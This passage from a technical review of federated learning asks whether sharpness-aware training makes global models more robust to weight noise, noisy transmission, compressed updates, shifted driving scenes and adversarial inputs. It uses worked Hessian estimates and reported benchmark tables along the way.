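If the client instead moves a distance ρ downhill before computing the gradient, the sign of the second term changes, and the update favours higher curvature along the gradient. A third version could move in a random direction. All three would use two gradient computations per step, and rescaling every update to the length of g would keep the step size equal. If the flatter loss causes the improvement, FedSAM should beat the random version, and the downhill version should do worst. Differences in training loss and client drift could also explain any differences in accuracy, so the experimenter would still need to compare the versions at equal training loss and report how far the clients moved during each round.

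## Does a flatter global model withstand noise and changed data better?

A flatter global model should lose less accuracy when small errors change its weights. Federated experiments with noisy transmission partly fit this, but none isolates flatness as the cause. Flatness does not directly guarantee robustness to changed inputs, and results on such inputs range from clear gains to none.

Robustness can mean four different things:

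- **Random weight noise:** radio transmission, analogue hardware or rounding changes every weight slightly, in no particular direction.
- **Worst-case weight changes:** the weights move a given distance in the direction that raises the loss most.
- **Corrupted or shifted inputs:** the weights stay the same, but the images are blurred, rainy or from a new place.
- **Adversarial inputs:** an attacker alters each input slightly to make the model misclassify it.

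The Hessian describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights, so flatness is directly relevant only to random weight noise and worst-case weight changes. Resistance to malicious clients is a separate property, because a client that returns false weights can move the average any distance, including well beyond the region where the model is flat.

### How much weight noise raises the loss

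Suppose each weight receives an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². In the second-order term ½εᵀHε, the products of different weights' errors average to zero, and each squared error averages to σ². This leaves

average rise ≈ ½σ² · trace(H)

The gradient term also averages to zero, so the estimate holds even when the model isn't at a minimum. By contrast, the worst change of length ρ raises the loss at a minimum by about ½ρ² · λ_max.

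With ρ = 0.05, FedAvg's λ_max of 93.5 gives a rise in loss of 0.117. FedASAM with averaging over rounds had a λ_max of 24.6, which gives a rise of 0.031. FedAvg's model had probably not reached a minimum, so its gradient would also contribute to the rise, and a gradient of length 1 would add another 0.05.

A low λ_max doesn't guarantee a low trace. Suppose one model has a million eigenvalues of 0.01, and another has a single eigenvalue of 100 and zeros elsewhere. Under a worst-case change of length 0.05, the loss rises by 0.00001 for the first model and 0.125 for the second. Under random noise with σ = 0.01, it rises by 0.5 for the first and 0.005 for the second, so the order reverses. The two CIFAR-100 models that Mendieta and colleagues measured are a milder case. They had almost the same λ_max, but their traces imply rises of 0.27 and 0.20 under the same random noise.

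The same formula applies to rounding the weights. If the allowed values are a distance Δ apart, the rounding error has a variance of about Δ²/12, so the loss rises by about Δ²·trace(H)/24. For weights between −1 and 1 and a trace of 4,000, rounding to 8 bits raises the loss by 0.01, and rounding to 4 bits raises it by 2.6.

A predicted rise of 2.6 is too large to trust, because the formula assumes that the curvature stays constant over the whole change. In the one-weight model that classifies dogs and cats, client A's loss has a curvature of 0.0177 at w = 4. If noise moves w by 3 in either direction with equal probability, the formula predicts a rise of 0.08, but the true rise is 0.14.

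The formula also needs adjusting when errors depend on the weights. Some hardware errors grow with the size of the weight, so each diagonal entry of the Hessian is multiplied by the square of the corresponding weight, much as in adaptive sharpness. Pruning is deterministic because it sets small weights to zero, and its effect depends on the curvature along one particular direction, which neither λ_max nor the trace measures.

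### SMRFL: noise on uploads and downloads

*Robust Federated Learning against Model Perturbation in Edge Networks* (Jin, Xiao and Li, 2025) tested whether client SAM helps when every transmission is noisy. Its method, SMRFL, is FedSAM except that client i receives the global model w plus download noise, and the server receives the client's trained weights wᵢ plus upload noise.

Jin and colleagues describe the noise only as a weight change of length at most ρ, so that one formula can cover channel noise, rounding error and privacy noise during training.

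They prove that over R rounds the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√R, the same rate as federated learning without noise. But the algorithm in their proof has no transmission noise. Clients start from exactly w, the server receives exactly wᵢ, and ρ is only the radius of SAM's uphill step, which must also shrink in proportion to 1/√R.

Noise added every round would stop the gradient from going to zero. Suppose the loss is ½w², local training halves the distance to the minimum each round, and transmission then adds noise with variance v to the average. The variance of w settles at 4v/3. Since the gradient is w, the average squared gradient settles at 4v/3 too.

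Jin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They applied noise to uploads, downloads or both, and compared SMRFL with FedAvg at several noise strengths. SMRFL was more accurate throughout. Noise did more harm on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and download noise did more harm than upload noise of the same strength.

Averaging over N clients divides the variance of both kinds of noise by N. Download noise may still do more harm, because each client also computes its gradients at weights that contain the full, unaveraged noise.

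The table gives test accuracies on MNIST with a noise strength of 0.06.

| Noise on | Data | FedAvg | SCAFFOLD | FedDyn | SMRFL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uploads | α = 0.05 | 90.67% | 87.31% | 86.21% | 96.20% |
| Uploads | α = 0.3 | 97.96% | 95.76% | 96.62% | 98.97% |
| Uploads | homogeneous | 98.56% | 97.15% | 97.09% | 99.34% |
| Downloads | α = 0.05 | 89.18% | 85.46% | 86.49% | 94.94% |
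| Downloads | α = 0.3 | 96.69% | 96.86% | 96.00% | 98.12% |
| Downloads | homogeneous | 97.93% | 97.52% | 96.98% | 99.01% |
| Both | α = 0.05 | 88.27% | 80.31% | 84.32% | 92.70% |
| Both | α = 0.3 | 95.99% | 88.73% | 95.67% | 97.92% |
| Both | homogeneous | 96.57% | 91.95% | 96.81% | 98.25% |

SMRFL leads in every row, by 4.4 to 5.8 points over FedAvg at α = 0.05 and by 0.8 to 1.9 points elsewhere. Without noise-free accuracies for the same settings, we can't tell whether these leads come from tolerance of noise or from better training.

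A fairer test is how much accuracy each method loses when download noise is added to upload noise. On homogeneous data, FedAvg loses 2.0 points and SMRFL loses 1.1, and the losses are almost the same at α = 0.3. At α = 0.05, however, FedAvg loses 2.4 points and SMRFL loses 3.5. By this measure, SMRFL tolerates the extra noise better when clients are fairly similar and worse when they differ most, although its accuracy is still higher.

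The noise was probably also far larger than the region that SAM is designed to flatten. Jin and colleagues equate noise strengths of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.12 with about 8, 11 and 14 decibels relative to the weights of the MNIST network. At 8 decibels, the noise has about six times the power of the weights, so 0.06 is most likely the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. In a network with 500,000 weights, the noise vector would then have a length of about 42, whereas SAM's best radius was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

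Jin and colleagues plotted the loss surface and found it flatter at ρ = 0.5 than at a small radius, where it looked as sharp as FedAvg's. They did not report λ_max or the trace. Accuracy on MNIST peaked at ρ = 0.3, so making the surface as flat as possible was not the best choice, even under noise.

### Noise that returns every round

Noise added to a finished model raises the loss in proportion to the curvature. Noise added during training has a different effect because later gradient steps remove part of it, and they do so more slowly where the loss is flat.

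In this example, the loss is ½cw², each client takes ten local steps per round at a learning rate of 0.1, and noise of variance v is added to the average at the end of a round. The table compares the rise in loss when noise is added once, at the minimum, with the level at which the loss settles when noise is added every round.

| Curvature c | Rise after one burst of noise | Long-run rise with noise every round |
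| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50v | 0.57v |
| 0.1 | 0.05v | 0.27v |
| 0.01 | 0.005v | 0.25v |

Reducing the curvature by a factor of 100 reduces the rise in loss from a single burst of noise by the same factor. When noise enters every training round, the same change in curvature reduces the rise in loss by only a little more than half, because errors accumulate along the flat direction. A flat minimum is therefore much more useful for running a finished model on noisy hardware than for training over a noisy channel. An experimenter can measure a finished model's noise tolerance by training it without noise, adding noise to the final weights and recording the rise in loss.

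### Compressed updates

Clients often compress their updates to send less data, and this also introduces errors. *Gradient Compression May Hurt Generalization* (Gu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied two compression methods. Stochastic quantisation rounds each entry up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For example, if the allowed values are 0.25 and 0.5, an entry of 0.3 becomes 0.25 with probability 80% and 0.5 with probability 20%. Top-k sparsification keeps only the largest entries and sets the rest to zero.

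When clients have similar data, their updates shrink toward the end of training, and so do the compression errors. When their data differs, each client's update can stay large even though the average update is small. The compression errors then keep pushing the global model to random points around the optimum, which Gu and colleagues argue would do less harm in a flat region.

They also report that compression itself makes the global model sharper. For a two-layer network trained on homogeneous data from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, λ_max was 7.56 without compression, 8.36 with 8-bit quantisation, 8.50 when clients sent only the largest 25% of entries, and 8.82 with 4-bit quantisation. With a Dirichlet α of 0.01, 8-bit quantisation raised it from 17.04 to 17.78. Heterogeneity more than doubled λ_max, while compression added between 4% and 17%. At a minimum of the loss, an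 increase in λ_max from 7.56 to 8.82 would raise the worst increase in loss within a radius of 0.05 from 0.009 to 0.011, which hardly matters.

If SAM helps by absorbing compression errors, its advantage should grow as compression gets harsher. These are test accuracies on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, one class per client and all clients in every round:

| Compression | FedAvg | FedSAM | FedLESAM | FedSynSAM |
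| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit quantisation | 68.38% | 70.07% | 69.70% | 71.70% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 68.55% | 70.40% | 69.69% | 71.56% |
| Largest 25% of entries | 62.72% | 63.69% | 63.49% | 68.05% |
| Largest 10% of entries | 57.50% | 57.78% | 57.97% | 63.60% |

FedSAM's advantage over FedAvg was 1.7 points with 8-bit quantisation but only 0.3 points with the harshest sparsification, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. On Fashion-MNIST, the advantage did grow, from 1.7 to 3.0 points. On CINIC-10, a larger set of small photographs, with α = 0.01 and 10 of 50 clients per round, FedSAM was 0.2 to 0.5 points less accurate than FedAvg under all four kinds of compression. Sparsification may be a poor test of noise tolerance, since it drops small entries systematically instead of adding random errors.

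FedSynSAM, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, was the most accurate in all these CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 runs. It aims the uphill step at the global loss with the help of artificial images:

1. For the first 30 rounds, clients train with FedSAM and the server stores each global model.
2. The server adjusts a small set of artificial images until a few training steps on them reproduce a stretch of the global model's path.
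3. It sends the images to the clients once.
4. For each later uphill step, a client mixes its own gradient with the gradient on the artificial images, in the proportion 0.9 to 0.1.

FedLESAM takes its uphill direction from the last change in the global model, which already contains compression errors. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues found that FedSynSAM's artificial images gave a direction closer to the true one. However, these images started from the output of an image generator, which may have given FedSynSAM information that the other methods lacked. On Fashion-MNIST, the images started from random noise, and FedSynSAM was still 1.1 to 3.8 points ahead of FedSAM when each client had one class.

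Methods that carry correction vectors from round to round did badly in some of these tests. On CIFAR-10 with one class per client and 4-bit quantisation, FedSMOO reached 47.1% accuracy and FedLESAM with FedDyn's regulariser reached only 26.8%. Gu and colleagues, who also compressed the correction vectors, suggest that compression errors damage them. SCAFFOLD also keeps such vectors, and it lost the most accuracy in Jin and colleagues' tests when noise affected both directions, which fits that explanation. But the CIFAR-10 comparison has no uncompressed runs, so these methods may have done badly on the one-class data even without compression.

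### From changed inputs to changed weights

One argument extends flatness from weights to inputs. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. If the input changes by δ, the output is the same as if the input had stayed the same and the weights had changed by E:

W(x + δ) = (W + E)x, where E = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖²

This holds because xᵀx = ‖x‖², so Ex = Wδ. The length of E is ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. If no change of length r or less to the first layer raises the loss on this example by more than s, then no input change with ‖Wδ‖ ≤ r‖x‖ does either.

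The weakness is that E depends on the example. Let the weights be W = (2, 1), the input x = (3, 4) and the change to the input δ = (0.5, 0). Adding δ to the input raises the output from 10 to 11, and adding E = (0.12, 0.16) to the weights has the same effect. For the input (4, −3), the same δ raises the output from 5 to 6, but adding the same E to the weights leaves it at 5. The weight change that matches δ for this input is (0.16, −0.12), which is at right angles to E.

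Corrupting 50,000 images would therefore correspond to 50,000 different weight changes. Sharpness of the global loss measures the effect of a single weight change on all the images together, so the loss could be flat in this sense even if each image has its own harmful weight change. A measure closer to image corruption would find the worst weight change for each image separately and average the resulting increases in loss. SAM on small batches is a step closer to this, but it still uses one weight change for a whole batch.

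Convolutional layers weaken the link further. They apply the same weights to many patches of an image, so a single E would have to reproduce the change in every patch, which is usually impossible. Rescaling is also a problem because it can change the size of the first layer's weights without changing the network's output for any input.

### Rain, countryside and corrupted images

Caldarola and colleagues tested models on conditions missing from each model's training data, using IDDA, a set of computer-generated driving scenes. The models label every pixel, for example as road or car, and are scored on the overlap between predicted and true regions. One test used countryside scenes, where the surroundings were new, and another used rain, where the appearance was new. Each client had images from all the training conditions in the mixed split, but from only one combination of city, camera position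 and weather in the separated split.

| Method | Countryside, mixed | Rain, mixed | Countryside, separated | Rain, separated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedAvg | 48.6% | 27.4% | 36.0% | 24.6% |
| FedSAM | 49.7% | 30.0% | 37.8% | 29.3% |
| FedASAM | 48.7% | 31.3% | 36.1% | 30.1% |
| FedAvg with averaging over rounds | 43.3% | 47.7% | 37.5% | 42.3% |
| FedASAM with averaging over rounds | 44.2% | 51.8% | 39.7% | 45.4% |

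FedSAM and FedASAM scored 2.6 to 5.5 points higher than FedAvg in rain. On the mixed split, both scored about 0.4 points below FedAvg in familiar conditions, so their gain in rain didn't come from being better overall. The rain result is the best evidence in these experiments that client SAM helps with shifted data. The benefit was small in the countryside, where FedASAM gained only 0.1 points on either split.

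Averaging FedAvg's models over rounds raised the score in rain by about 20 points on the mixed split but lowered the score in the countryside by 5 points. A generally more robust model should have improved in both. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, averaging FedAvg's models raised λ_max, so flatness is unlikely to explain the gain in rain.

Batch normalisation offers another explanation, because it relies on image statistics that rain changes. SiloBN, which keeps these statistics on each client instead of averaging them, raised FedAvg's score in rain on the separated split from 24.6% to 39.7% without seeking flatness. Adding SAM to SiloBN gained another 0.4 points and adding ASAM gained 1.1, compared with 4.7 and 5.5 points without SiloBN. Much of the apparent benefit of flatness in rain may therefore come from partly compensating for unsuitable statistics. In the countryside, SiloBN scored 32.8%,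 below FedAvg, and adding ASAM raised this to 35.2%.

Caldarola and colleagues also tested their CIFAR models on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression artefacts. At the highest of five severity levels, FedASAM did best, either alone or with averaging over rounds. But FedASAM was already ahead of FedAvg on clean images, by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with one class per client and 20 clients per round, so its higher accuracy on corrupted images doesn't by itself show that it is more robust. A more robust model would lose less accuracy when the images are corrupted. If one model falls from 76% to 46% and another from 68% to 38%, the first is more accurate on corrupted images, but both have lost 30 points.

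Andriushchenko and colleagues found several cases in centralised training where sharper models had lower error on shifted data, the opposite of what the flatness argument predicts.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial change to an input can be too small for a person to notice and still alter the model's prediction. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work which found that such attacks could reduce the accuracy of leading federated models to 0%, and that centralised models resisted them better.

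Alfarra and colleagues measured how large an input change a model provably withstands. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and averages the predictions. If the likeliest class has an average probability p_A and the next one p_B, the prediction cannot change for any input change of length up to

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

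where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64. A variant of the method covers rotations and shifts of the image.

In one experiment, 4, 10 or 20 clients each received a random share of CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on rotated images. With 4 clients, a client training alone could get an accurate and robust model. With 10 or 20, FedAvg improved robustness to rotation over training alone, by more than 20 points in the best case. Access to more data can therefore make a model much more robust to changed inputs without any step that seeks flatness.

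Alfarra and colleagues also trained a global model on unmodified images and let each client fine-tune it on noisy, rotated or shifted ones. In every case, fine-tuning made the model more robust to the type of change used in that training. These experiments show that training on the expected change is a more direct way to improve robustness than seeking a flatter model, though they didn't measure flatness.

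Adversarial training applies the same idea to attacks. Clients look for the most harmful small change to each training image and train on the result. Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Smoothness Approximation Method Facilitate Generalization for Federated Adversarial Learning?*, combined this with a search for flatter weights. In one of their three variants, the client computes Q gradients at randomly shifted weights and averages them:

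w ← w − (η/Q) · Σ_q ∇L_adv(w + γu_q)

L_adv is the loss on the altered images, and each u_q is a random point in a ball of radius 1. Where the loss is smooth, averaging over such shifts adds approximately this penalty for a model with d weights:

γ² · trace(H) / (2(d + 2))

The method therefore favours a low trace of the adversarial loss, but the penalty can be very small. With 1.66 million weights, γ = 1 and a trace of 4,000, the penalty is about 0.001.

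Of the three variants tested on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the one using random weight shifts had the smallest gap between training and test accuracy. Of the other two, one replaced the adversarial loss with a surrogate and the other relied on a very wide network. Stronger attacks and more heterogeneous clients widened the gap, while spreading the data over more clients narrowed it. Giving less weight to clients with a high adversarial loss also helped.

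These results suggest that smoothing over the weights can help adversarial training generalise to new data. But a model with a smaller gap is not necessarily more robust. Ding and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the gap for each variant, and all three bounds grow with the number of rounds.
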